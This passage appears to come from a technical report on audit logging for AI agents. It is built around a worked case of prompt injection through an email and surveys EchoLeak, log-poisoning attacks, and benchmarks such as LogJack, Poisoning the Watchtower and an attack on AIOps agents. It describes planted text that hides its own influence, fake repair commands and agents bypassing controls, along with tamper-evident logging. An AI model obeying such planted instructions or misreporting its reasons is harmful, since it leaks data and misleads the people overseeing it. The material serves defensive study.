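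In the public vulnerability database GCVE, the record supplied by Microsoft classes the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. An audit log should follow the same path, from the model's output to whatever displays it. For each link or image, the harness can record these fields:

- its address, as a hash and a pointer to the content store
- the input segment that contains the same domain, if there is one
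- the filter's version and verdict
- whether the client loaded it automatically or after a click
- the final destination of the request

The last two are the hardest to get because the request leaves from the user's device. The operator can route all images through its own server and log the requests there. That server has to follow any forwarded requests, because in EchoLeak the browser contacted only a Microsoft domain. The harness should log the answer before and after filtering, because a link that the filter missed appears in both versions.

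The attacker's email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the answer gave no sign that an outside email had influenced it. An investigator relying on the answer's citations would have missed the email, but an input manifest would have listed it with integrity label 0.

Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft (2025) says its defences include deterministic blocking of known exfiltration methods, but an attacker may find an unknown one. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw that could let an outsider obtain information from Copilot.

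### Whether to log the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. For t-31, the reasoning might include "The user prefers invoices to go to the new address". An investigator could then search memory for that preference and find m-9 within minutes. Reasoning can also describe a request as odd before the model carries on anyway, which no other record would show.

A model's stated reason for an action is weak evidence of cause, because the model may misreport why it acted. An attacker's text can also suggest a false explanation, just as the EchoLeak email suppressed a true one. No verdict on a rule should therefore depend on the stated reason. An investigator should treat it as a lead and test it by checking the lineage of the tool call's arguments or by repeating the turn without the suspected segment.

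Reasoning also tends to repeat what the model has read, including customer names, account details and parts of confidential documents. If the operator deletes an email at a customer's request, its contents may remain in the recorded reasoning of every turn that used it. Reasoning text belongs in the content store, with the same labels as the turn's input, tighter access controls than ordinary output and a short retention period.

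Some harnesses send the reasoning from one turn back to the model in the next. That reasoning is then part of the input, so the manifest has to list it as a segment. If the operator deletes the text early, nobody can rebuild the later turns.

### Delegation and rollback

An agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which has its own input and makes its own tool calls. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses an outside extension that obtains sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, an investigator can see which agent made the request but not who started the task or how B came to use that extension.

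Guda and colleagues found a similar gap in their credit system, where the log contained the tool calls but nobody could match them to the applicants' cases. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the actual reasons, so the company had to know which document had contributed which factor. To do this, it used messages between agents as its main unit of audit evidence instead of calls to models. Every record also needs a case identifier, which sub-agents pass on.

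A rollback after a failed task can restore files and remove memory entries, but it can't recall an email.

| Event | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| Delegation | Parent turn and case; sub-agent and model version; task; segments passed, with labels; permissions and approvals passed; result, with lineage and labels |
| Rollback | Reason and requester; snapshots of files, transcript and memory; cache identifier; memory writes undone; outside effects that remain; approvals already used |

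A program can check that a sub-agent received no permission that its parent lacked. In Xu and colleagues' design, a sub-agent's uses of an approval count against its parent's limit, so two agents can't each use up the same approval. A rollback must leave the count of uses unchanged, because it can't recall an email already sent under the approval.

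## Storing text that an attacker wrote

The records of session s1 refer to the email that started the attack, seg-41, by its identifier and hash. The operator also has to keep the email itself, because an investigator needs it exactly as it arrived, including any invisible characters that the attack may depend on. But those characters can exploit flaws in the software that displays the log, and a language model that reads the log may follow the email's instructions, as the assistant did.

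### Why an approximate copy is not enough

Logging software often changes text before storing it, for example by redacting personal data and leaving placeholders. The most important string in seg-41 is an email address, which is the kind of data redaction filters replace. If the filter replaces every address with the same placeholder, an investigator can't tell the attacker's address from the supplier's, or match either to the recipient of tool call c-5.

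A log that truncates long text to its first 1,000 bytes will omit an instruction that an attacker puts after a page of small talk.

Clean-up removes characters that seem to have no purpose. If an attacker puts a zero-width space in the middle of "invoice", the word looks the same on screen, but a filter that searches for "invoice" may not find it. If the log drops the extra character, nobody can see why the filter failed. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, also includes invisible counterparts of the ordinary letters. An attacker can use them to write a sentence that a person can't see but a model may still read. After clean-up, the logged email would look harmless and wouldn't explain the assistant's behaviour.

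Such characters can also arrive in text that few people think of as content, such as directory names. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) describes a flaw in the agent OpenClaw, which copied the name of its current directory into its system prompt without cleaning it. A directory name with control or format characters could inject text into the prompt. The entry rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10. Cleaning directory names before logging them would have removed the evidence of such an attack.

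### Parsers, terminals and web viewers

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which proposes a system for investigating break-ins, assumes that attackers write part of the log. They choose file names, request parameters and the name their browser reports. A cloud service that records these verbatim passes them to every program that reads the log. Decoys, which defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the risk because an intruder can write text in them and expect a defender to read it.

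**Line-based parsers.** Many log files have one entry per line. If the harness copies an email's decoded subject into such a file and the subject contains a line break, the text after the break looks like a new entry. An attacker could forge an entry in which u17 approves c-5, and a program checking the approval rule would then report that the system had followed it. The public catalogue of software weaknesses lists this flaw as CWE-117. A standard JSON writer prevents it by writing the line break as an escape code, such as `\n`, inside the field. Code that builds JSON by joining strings may not, because a quotation mark in the subject can end the field early.

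A terminal acts on control codes in the text it prints. Some codes set colours, but others move the cursor or erase lines, so one log entry can hide another on the screen without changing the log file. In some terminals, control codes can also change the window title or the clipboard. A safe log viewer prints every control code as visible characters.

A web-based log viewer that inserts logged text into a page unchanged may run any script the text contains. This attack, called stored cross-site scripting, is especially dangerous in a log viewer because the script runs with the investigator's access rights. The viewer has to encode the text so that it displays as plain characters. It should also not load images linked in the text, since the attacker can learn from an image request that someone has opened the text.

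Encoding text for a log file does not make it safe to display. A line break escaped in a JSON file becomes a real line break again when a viewer decodes the file. Zhang and colleagues sort OpenClaw's flaws by the component that needs fixing, and they assign the flaw involving logged headers to the code that writes the log. Encoding the headers there protects the file, but each viewer still has to encode the text for its own display.

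### When a language model reads the log

Encoding protects software that reacts to particular characters, but it does little for a model, which responds to the meaning of the text. Operators now use models to sort alerts, summarise incidents and find faults, so an attacker's text can reach a second model through the log.

OpenClaw also had a flaw of this kind. According to GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), it logged certain headers of incoming connection requests without cleaning them or limiting their length. Anyone who could reach the agent's gateway could write to the log without authenticating. Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, reports that the headers had room for nearly 15 kilobytes of text. Eye Security, which found the flaw, describes a possible attack in which a user asks OpenClaw for help with a fault, the agent reads its own log, and the attacker's text enters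 the model's input.

In Kerkhofs's test, OpenClaw recognised the planted text and refused to act on it. GitLab rates the impact as low, at 3.1 out of 10. According to OpenClaw's advisory, quoted in *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026), the impact is also limited if no model or other automated system reads the log. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13. The case shows how an outsider can put text into an agent's log, but not that anyone has used this to cause harm.

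#### Misleading labels and summaries

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often planted text changes a model's assessment of an attack. They generated 200 log entries for each test condition, 120 of them recording attacks such as attempts to manipulate a database. They added text to one field of each malicious entry and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to classify the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted the planted text as successful if the model called the entry harmless, left out or played down the attack, or recommended doing nothing.

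They tried four kinds of planted text: direct commands to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and commands made to look encoded. They also tested four ways of presenting the logs. One had no defence, and another marked each field as untrusted data. The other two combined this marking with either a keyword filter or a fixed set of answers. The table shows the success rates for the two most effective kinds of text:

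| Planted text and task | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and keyword filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, classification | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Imitated structure, classification | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitated structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
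| Imitated structure, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Averaged over all four kinds of text and all three tasks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6 percent without a defence to 11.8 percent with fixed answers. But in classification, false authority succeeded more than twice as often with fixed answers as it did when the fields were only marked. Pandey and Bhujang note that the model still reads the false claim before it answers. This explains why fixed answers might not help, but not why they would increase the success rate.

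Summaries are also hard to check. When the planted text imitated the log's structure and there was no defence, 96 percent of the summaries were misleading, but none contained an explicit verdict that the entry was harmless. A program that searched for such a verdict would have missed every misleading summary.

Direct commands never changed a classification, although a simple simulator that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research had predicted that they would succeed 92 percent of the time against an undefended system. Findings about which attacks work can go out of date, including this study's, since it tested one older model on artificial logs.

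#### Executing planted commands

A model that can run commands can do more damage than one that only writes summaries. *LogJack* (Harsh Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that debug cloud systems. The benchmark places 42 texts in five kinds of cloud logs and reports; 32 contain a planted command and 10 are harmless. Many of the commands looked like repair instructions from a company manual. Each model read each text five times, and the test harness intercepted every command before it could run.

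The table compares two prompts, one that allowed the agent to fix problems and one that added an instruction not to carry out any fixes. The last two columns count every dangerous command the agents tried to run when allowed to fix problems, including commands the model came up with itself.

| Model | Planted command, fixes allowed | Planted command, fixes forbidden | Any dangerous command, attack texts | Any dangerous command, harmless texts |
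|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands about as often on harmless texts as on attack texts, but the attack still had an effect. In 14 of the 25 attack runs where it tried a dangerous command, the command was an exact copy of the planted one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack runs and never on harmless texts. It never copied a planted command, but the planted text seems to have influenced it, even though it recognised an injection in 115 of the 160 attack runs.

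Telling the model in the prompt not to make fixes worked well for most models, but a model can disobey an instruction, and Llama still tried the planted command in 30 percent of runs. Removing the tool that runs commands gives an operator a firmer guarantee. Shah recommends either removing that tool or requiring a person to approve every change.

Prompt-injection filters were little help. Microsoft's filter caught 1 of the 32 attack texts, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier caught 1 but also flagged a harmless text. Amazon's filter does not inspect the results of tool calls, so Shah gives no detection rate for it. All of the filters detected the same commands when Shah presented them without the surrounding log text. Shah wrote the attack texts by hand and gave the agents unusually broad tools, so real agents may be harder to exploit. The test also identified dangerous commands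 by matching them against patterns that nobody had validated.

#### Agents that run infrastructure

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. The attacker had no privileged access and no prior knowledge of how the system worked inside. The attack had four steps:

1. A program finds the pages and functions that the application offers to the public.
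2. It sends faulty requests containing the attacker's text, and the application logs the errors together with that text.
3. The errors trigger an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the log, where the attacker's text gives a plausible cause for the errors and a harmful "repair", such as installing an old version of a program with a known flaw.

The researchers tested three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, running each combination five times. In about 90 percent of the 180 trials, the agent proposed the same repair as the attacker. A language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 or so judgments they checked by hand.

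Ten standard prompt-injection phrases never worked, even though each was tried three times in the setting that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of those runs. False explanations worked better because they looked like answers to the question the agent was investigating. Agents also added accurate details, such as the exact version of the web server, which could make a false diagnosis more convincing to a reviewer.

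The proposed defence, AIOpsShield, hides outsiders' text from the agent. Before the agent goes into service, the operator sends faulty requests containing a unique marker and searches the logs for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. While the agent runs, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with placeholders such as "User#12", always using the same placeholder for the same text. The original log stays unchanged for human investigators. None of the attacks succeeded with this defence in place.

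That result depends on finding every field that outsiders can write to. The same program found the fields for both the attack and the defence, so the test provides little evidence about fields that the program misses. Masking also suits diagnosing server faults, which rarely depends on what a user typed. It would equally suit a model that checks whether c-5 had an approval, but a model can't judge whether seg-41 is an attack without reading it.

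### A content store for hostile text

The harness can keep the exact text and still protect the readers of the log by storing the two separately. For each piece of text it would work as follows:

1. **Store the original bytes once.** The harness writes the email to the content store before any other code parses or cleans it. The store gives it a new identifier and refuses to overwrite it. If the harness then converts the email to plain text for the model, it stores the converted text as a separate object. An instruction may be visible in only one of the two versions.
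2. **Log only a description.** The record contains the identifier, hash, length, byte offsets, source and labels. It contains no subject line, sender name or file name, because an attacker can choose all of these. The harness generates every identifier itself.
3. **Encode the text for each display.** The viewer converts control codes, invisible characters and markup into visible text. It does this when someone opens the text, so the stored bytes stay unchanged.
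4. **Show a short preview marked as untrusted.** Most questions need only a few lines. The preview has no working links and loads no images.
5. **Restrict and log every read.** Investigators need a separate permission for the full text. The harness records who opened it, when and for what reason.
6. **Keep the store away from other systems.** Search indexes, the assistant's memory and training data must not include its contents. If T1's document search indexed the store, an ordinary question could bring seg-41 back into the assistant's input.

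The harness should finish storing the text before sending it to the model. If the write fails, the harness can refuse to use the text. An operator who prefers to keep the assistant running can let it continue, but the harness should then log that the text is missing. Otherwise, an investigator will later find a pointer to text that was never stored.

If a model has to read stored text, the harness should treat the text as new outside input, give the model no tools that change anything, and label the model's summary 0. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes how such a label was lost in OpenClaw, which put output from background programs into messages marked as coming from the trusted system. Text in that output could then influence later turns. Pandey and Bhujang would also require the model to name the fields that support a verdict of "harmless", and would not let it recommend inaction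 unless a program can check the evidence.

#### The stored form of seg-41

An attacker-controlled span is the part of a segment, down to its exact bytes, that an outsider could have written. Suppose the text of seg-41 starts with a time and a message number from T1's own mail server, and everything after that comes from the sender. The log would describe it like this, with made-up values:

| Field | Value for seg-41 |
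|---|---|
| Object in the content store | obj-58213, written at 09:13:52 |
| Length | 1,204 bytes |
| Hash | Keyed hash, 64 characters; key version 5 |
| Attacker-controlled span | Bytes 96 to 1,203, which is 1,108 bytes |
| Source | Mail-reading tool, call c-1; outside sender |
| Integrity label | 0 |
| Confidentiality label | Private to u17, tenant T1 |
| Made from | obj-58212, the email as received; 5,870 bytes; converter version 9 |

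The offsets count bytes, starting at 0, because programs count characters differently. A common emoji has a length of one in Python and two in JavaScript, and takes up four bytes in UTF-8. A character offset could therefore point to different text in different programs.

The span lets a program check where a tool argument came from. If the recipient of c-5 matches bytes inside the span, an outsider could have written that address. The whole segment keeps the label 0, even though the mail server supplied its first 96 bytes.

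When an investigator opens the preview, the viewer might show this:

`UNTRUSTED, outside email: Hello,\u000A\u000AWe have moved to a new acc\u200Bounts system. [...]`

The code `\u000A` stands for a line break and `\u200B` for a zero-width space. An ordinary mail program would not show either code, so the investigator would probably not notice that somebody had split the word "accounts".

### Why the hash needs a key

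Guessing the text behind an ordinary hash can take very little time. Suppose a log stores the hash of a nine-digit customer number. There are 10⁹, or one billion, such numbers. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in

10⁹ ÷ 10⁷ = 100 seconds,

and will find the right one after 50 seconds on average. Someone who expects to do this often can calculate all the hashes once and keep them in a table. At 32 bytes per hash, the table takes up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Adding a different random value to each number before hashing makes such a table useless. But if the log also shows the random value, an attacker still needs only 100 seconds for each record.

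Longer texts are not necessarily safer. If a company sends every customer the same letter with only the number changed, anyone with a copy can insert each possible number and compare the hashes. That still takes at most a billion guesses, although each takes slightly longer. The harness should therefore use a key for all content hashes, not just those of short texts.

If the secret key is 256 random bits, someone who has the log but not the key would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ keys (about 10⁷⁷), which would take around 10⁷⁰ seconds at ten million keys a second. The protection depends entirely on keeping the key secret, so the key belongs in a separate service that the harness can use but readers of the log can't.

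Because equal texts have equal keyed hashes, a reader can still see which values occur most often and may guess what they are.

A log reader who can also send text to the assistant can test guesses another way. T1's administrator could email the assistant a suspected address, find its hash in T1's log, and compare it with the hashes in other records. Separate keys for each tenant prevent such comparisons across tenants. Within a tenant, the operator can limit who sees the hashes of sensitive values.

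An outside auditor can't check a keyed hash without the key, and an auditor who has the key can use it to guess the values behind other hashes. The harness can instead hash each text with a different random value and keep that value beside the text in the content store. The operator can then give the auditor one text and its random value without exposing any others. But equal texts no longer have equal hashes, so analysts can't use these hashes to find repeated addresses. If the operator needs to support both auditors and analysts, the harness can store both kinds of hash.

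If the operator changes the key, old and new hashes of the same text no longer match. The record of seg-41 therefore includes the key version.

### How much text to capture

OpenTelemetry leaves message text out of traces by default because the text can be sensitive and large. It considers spans a suitable place for the text when the volume is manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the storage complies with them, for instance in testing. For production systems with sensitive data or too much text, it recommends storing the text externally and putting references in the spans, so that the text can have separate access rules.

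The external option is close to the content store described above. Tracing software can pass the text to a function that the operator supplies, and should do so even for traces that the sampler drops. The function normally records a reference to the stored text on the span. If the sampler drops the span, that reference is lost but the text remains in storage, so the audit record needs its own reference. The function may also change the text, so the harness has to store and hash the original first. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had not defined a common format for references, and one vendor's viewer might therefore be unable to follow another vendor's references.

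AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends removing all personal data before logs reach storage. It calls this the only reliable place to do it, because personal data in a log makes every later access a data-protection concern. The rule is good for ordinary logs, which many people and programs read, but it is harder to apply reliably to an agent's log because AWS also wants that log to include the reasons for each decision. A model's stated reasons often repeat what it has read, so the redaction filter has to catch personal data every time it is repeated.

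If the rule had also applied to the content store, it would have damaged the evidence in the worked case. A filter would have removed an address in session s1, and the operator could not have recovered it by the time of the loss. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the full text of tool arguments, transcripts and lost constraints in an encrypted or access-controlled store. For screenshots, they accept some loss of detail and suggest cropping images or removing personal data before archiving.

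The privacy objection to such a store is serious, because an email assistant's store collects emails from people who never chose to use the assistant, and a single mistake can expose them all. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database of the AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys. The same mistake would have exposed far less if the log had held only identifiers and keyed hashes, with the text in another system that had its own access rules.

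Separating the text from the log therefore reduces the damage from a leaked log, but not from a leaked content store. To limit the damage from a leaked content store, the operator has to keep less text or delete it sooner. One way is to store every segment briefly and keep longer only those that led to a memory entry or supplied a tool argument. By step 7 of session s1, the lineage of m-9 already included seg-41, so the harness could have marked the email for longer storage without recognising the attack. An injection filter would be a poor basis for this choice, because the best one that Dash and colleagues tested missed more than half of the attacks without detectable patterns.

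This selection depends on complete lineage. An email may cause the assistant to skip a confirmation question without any of its text being copied into a memory entry or tool argument, and the harness would then delete the email with the rest. The operator can preserve more of these emails by also keeping the complete input of every turn that sent something outside the company, but this means storing more private mail.

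Analysts can use a masked copy for everyday work. If the harness replaces each address with a consistent placeholder, as AIOpsShield does for its agents, an analyst who sees "address-7" in seg-41, m-9 and c-5 could connect them without learning the address. The analyst would need the original only to contact the supplier, give evidence to the police or examine how the attack worked.

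## Keeping the log complete and unaltered

The records from session s1 are the operator's proof that the attacker's address came from an email and not from u17. The operator can lose that proof if somebody changes or deletes a record, or if the harness fails to write one. Hashes and signatures reveal changes to existing records, but to find events that the harness didn't record, the operator has to compare the log with another source.

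### Levels of protection against alteration

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Level | Protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Anyone with write access can change records unnoticed | Everything |
| 1, append-only | The store refuses to delete or reorder records | An auditor has to trust whoever runs the store |
| 2, hash-chained | Each record is tied to the one before it by a hash | Someone can recalculate the whole chain or remove its end |
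| 3, signed | A digital signature lets outsiders check records or batches | Someone can remove the newest records, or sign false ones with a stolen key |

The operator of the email assistant needs both append-only storage and a hash chain, because a higher level doesn't replace a lower one. Append-only storage prevents a deletion, while a hash chain only reveals it afterwards, when the record may be permanently lost. For compliance logs, AWS recommends write-once storage, where an object can't be changed or deleted before a set date.

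Protection has to start when the harness writes the record. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added later can't rule out changes made before it. If the operator signs the records of s1 on the day u17 complains, the signature can't show whether anyone changed them in the previous nine days.

No level makes new records trustworthy once an intruder controls the machine that writes them. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore claims to protect only records written before the break-in.

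### What a hash chain catches

For record r(i), the harness calculates

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i)),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and h(0) is a fixed starting value. It stores h(i) with the record. Suppose a short log has four records:

- r(1): the assistant reads seg-41
- r(2): the harness creates the summary seg-44
- r(3): the harness saves m-9
- r(4): session s1 ends

A program checks the log by recalculating every hash from h(0) onwards.

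| What someone does to the stored log | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Changes a label in r(2) | h(2) no longer matches |
| Changes r(2) and replaces h(2) | h(3) no longer matches, because it was made from the old h(2) |
| Deletes r(3) with its hash | h(4) no longer matches |
| Swaps r(2) and r(3) | h(2) no longer matches |
| Deletes r(4) with its hash | Nothing |
| Changes r(2) and recalculates h(2), h(3) and h(4) | Nothing |

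The last two changes go unnoticed because the remaining log is a valid chain. Recalculating a chain is also quick. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system that checks tool calls in an operating system's kernel, reports that writing one chained record takes 0.73 microseconds. At that speed, an intruder could rebuild a chain of a million records in under a second.

Signatures stop an intruder without the key from rebuilding the chain, but they don't reveal whether records have been deleted from the end. In tests of a signed chain, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) detected every change to a record's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but did not detect deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

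The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of records where the log's administrators can't change it. If that copy shows four records and h(4), a log that stops at r(3) is incomplete, and a rebuilt chain ends in the wrong hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, provides the latest hash for this purpose and suggests keeping it in write-once storage or a public append-only list. Publishing the hash also exposes an operator who shows different auditors different versions of the log.

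Records written since the hash was last sent out remain unprotected. If the harness writes one record a second and sends out the hash after every 100 records, an intruder can remove up to 100 seconds of history unnoticed.

### Proving one record with a Merkle tree

A chain is inefficient when an outsider needs to check a single record. To prove that r(1) belongs to a log of a million records, the operator would have to hand over all the later ones so that the auditor could recalculate the latest hash. At the average record size Shah and Kathrotia measured, those records would total about 524 megabytes, and much of that data would be about other customers.

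A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. The harness hashes the four records above to get a, b, c and d. It then calculates e = H(a, b) and f = H(c, d), and publishes the root, H(e, f). To prove that r(3) is in the log, the operator gives the auditor r(3), d and e. The auditor hashes r(3) to get c, calculates f from c and d, and checks that H(e, f) equals the published root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for n records needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up. One million is between 2¹⁹ (524,288) and 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so a proof for one million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

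*Agent Flight Recorder* combines both methods. It builds a tree for every batch of records and links the batches in a chain of their own:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)),

where M(t) is the root of batch t. Removing a whole batch breaks this chain. In a test, the researchers tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, including the last two. The record chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both at the last record, because each record in this format holds only its predecessor's hash. With trees added, the check found all of them.

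The perfect score depends partly on the test using 10,000 events in batches of 100, which put the last event in a finished batch. In a running log, up to 99 of the newest records can be in a batch that has not yet closed. An intruder who can replace both the records and the stored roots can recalculate them to match. According to the paper, detecting after a break-in that the end of the log has been removed requires a copy on another machine.

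It sends its roots to a public blockchain. Based on measured usage and assumed fees, this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum. According to the paper, a chain in write-once storage is enough for one company's internal audits. A blockchain is more useful when two companies are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes.

### What the protection costs

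| System | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | Writing one chained record | 0.73 µs |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Building and storing a structured record with all protections | About 48 µs (median) |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks on a request with one tool call, mostly verifying signatures | About 174 µs (average) |

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports a total of 48 microseconds, about 27 more than the 20.3 microseconds plain logging took in the same test. A protected record took 512 bytes and a plain one 272, but most of the increase came from additional fields, since the structured record took 476 bytes without any protection. The slowest one percent of events took about 30 milliseconds or more because closing a batch includes preparing the blockchain transaction. A harness can do that in the background.

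Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a firewall that checks and logs each tool call. This is the much larger figure that Nian and colleagues cite, and it includes scanning and policy checks. Yuan and colleagues don't time the hashing and signing separately, but the other systems' results suggest that these steps take up little of the total. An operator who already has a policy check can therefore add a protected log with very little extra delay.

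### Records that nobody wrote

If the harness never wrote the record of c-5, the chain is still valid without it. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Sequence numbers expose records lost on the way to the store if the harness assigns each number when the event happens. For example, if the store receives 1041, 1042 and 1044, record 1043 is missing. If the store numbered records on arrival instead, there would be no gap to show the loss.

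A gap in the sequence numbers appears only when a later record arrives. If the logging process fails, the log stops, which looks the same as a period with no activity. To distinguish the two, the harness can write a short heartbeat record every minute with the time and the latest sequence number. If more than a minute passes without a record, something has failed.

Start and end markers do the same for parts of a run. The harness records that c-5 is about to run before contacting the mail server, and records the result afterwards. If a crash happens in between, the log has a start marker without an end marker, and an investigator can check the mail server to see whether the invoice was sent. A session's end marker can also include the number of records the session produced.

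All these methods assume that the harness tried to log the event. If a programmer adds a tool and forgets the logging call, no sequence number goes missing. An agent that runs shell commands can start a program that sends an email without the harness's email tool. Only a source that doesn't depend on the harness can reveal such events:

| Independent source | What to compare with the log | What the source can miss |
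|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Message identifiers | Emails sent through another server |
| Memory store | Every entry and its version | Entries created and deleted between two comparisons |
| Network proxy | Connections and their destinations | Traffic that doesn't pass through the proxy |
| Kernel of the operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The user and tool call behind an operation; actions that stay within one program's memory |

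An email that is on the mail server's list but not in the log is an unlogged action. An email that is in the log but not on the server's list is harder to interpret, because the call may have failed or the server may have lost its own record. If the log and the server record the same identifier for each email, the operator can match entries exactly. Otherwise, the operator has to match times and recipients, and two similar emails sent in the same minute are hard to tell apart.

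### Measuring which actions a control can check

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, turn this kind of comparison into a test of security controls. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including ordinary tool calls, direct network connections, background processes that outlive the call that started them, and scheduled tasks. They work out which of these paths a control can check in each of eight arrangements, including one with no control.

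By this analysis, a gateway in front of the remote tool servers reliably checks 1 of the 15 paths. Routing local tool servers through it too raises this to 3. The harness's own permission system checks 5, and a control in the operating system's kernel could check 13. Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel, even a gateway combined with harness permissions. However, the kernel control detects that a program opened a file but not which tool call or session was responsible.

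To test the analysis, guardscope runs a fixed set of 15 actions and compares each control's decision records with the observations of a separate kernel sensor. It classifies each action as checked by the control, bypassing the control, or prevented by something else, such as a blocked network. A control's record of a denial counts only if the sensor detected no trace of the action. Before each run, guardscope sends an action that the control must deny, and starts the run only if the denial appears in the log. This check is worth copying in production because it tests the control and its logging together.

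Harness permissions and a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect without any check. The kernel control ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Together, the two sets of controls would have missed only a network message of a type that ActPlane doesn't monitor, though Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together.

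ActPlane's result is well below what the analysis allows for a kernel control, which Toyoda and colleagues attribute to the events ActPlane monitors, not to its position. The 15 test actions covered only 4 of the 15 paths, so the outcomes for the other 11 come from reasoning alone. A script replayed the actions without a model, so the test is repeatable but does not measure how often agents leave the monitored paths. "Checked" also does not mean that the control made the right decision.

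A bypassed action is one for which the control wrote no decision record in the audit log. AEGIS can also miss such actions, since it doesn't cover calls made outside the software it instruments. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes running the tool gateway in protected hardware that can prove which code it runs. An auditor could then check that nobody had switched off the logging, but the researchers haven't built this.

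### When the log store is unavailable

If the log store fails at 10:01, just before c-5, the harness has to stop the assistant, queue the records or continue without them. The US standards institute NIST covers this decision in control AU-5 of its catalogue SP 800-53. According to CSF Tools' *AU-5*, an organisation must alert designated people within a set time and take any further actions it has chosen, such as overwriting the oldest records, shutting down or no longer generating records. Open Security Architecture adds that an organisation may decide to do nothing beyond the alert.

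Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* describes a stricter extension of the control. If audit logging fails, the system must shut down fully or partly, or run with reduced functions, unless it has another way to log.

| Response | Cost | Position under AU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the assistant | Users lose the service, and anyone who can overload the log store can switch it off | Permitted; one of the options under AU-5(4) |
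| Queue records locally | A disk failure loses them, and they are easier to alter before delivery | Permitted; could count as another way to log under AU-5(4) |
| Continue unlogged | Rules become undecidable for that period, and an attacker may cause the outage on purpose | Permitted with an alert, but not under AU-5(4) |

Queuing records needs the fewest resources of any response to a short outage. At a million events a day and 524 bytes each, ten gigabytes of disk hold about 19 days of records, not counting the text. The agent must not be able to access the queue, and the harness should keep sending the latest hash to its separate location so that later changes to the queue can be detected.

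A queue can still fill up, and Shah and Kathrotia list deliberate flooding as an unsolved problem. Limiting events per tenant at least stops one customer's mail from filling the queue for everyone. When the queue is nearly full, the assistant could keep reading and summarising mail but refuse to save memories or send anything. This would keep part of the service running without letting the most consequential actions go unlogged. Once the store is available again, the harness should record when the outage began and ended and which sequence numbers are missing.

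Overwriting the oldest records is a poor response when the log may hold evidence of a memory attack. Cloudaware's *AU-5 Response to Audit Logging Process Failures (L)(M)(H)* gives overwriting them as the required action under FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services. In the worked case, the records of s1 are nine days older than the loss, so the store would overwrite them first.

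### How long to keep records

AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. A fixed period doesn't fit memory writes well, because the assistant might not retrieve an entry like m-9 until a year after it was written. The retention period for a write record should start when the harness deletes the entry.

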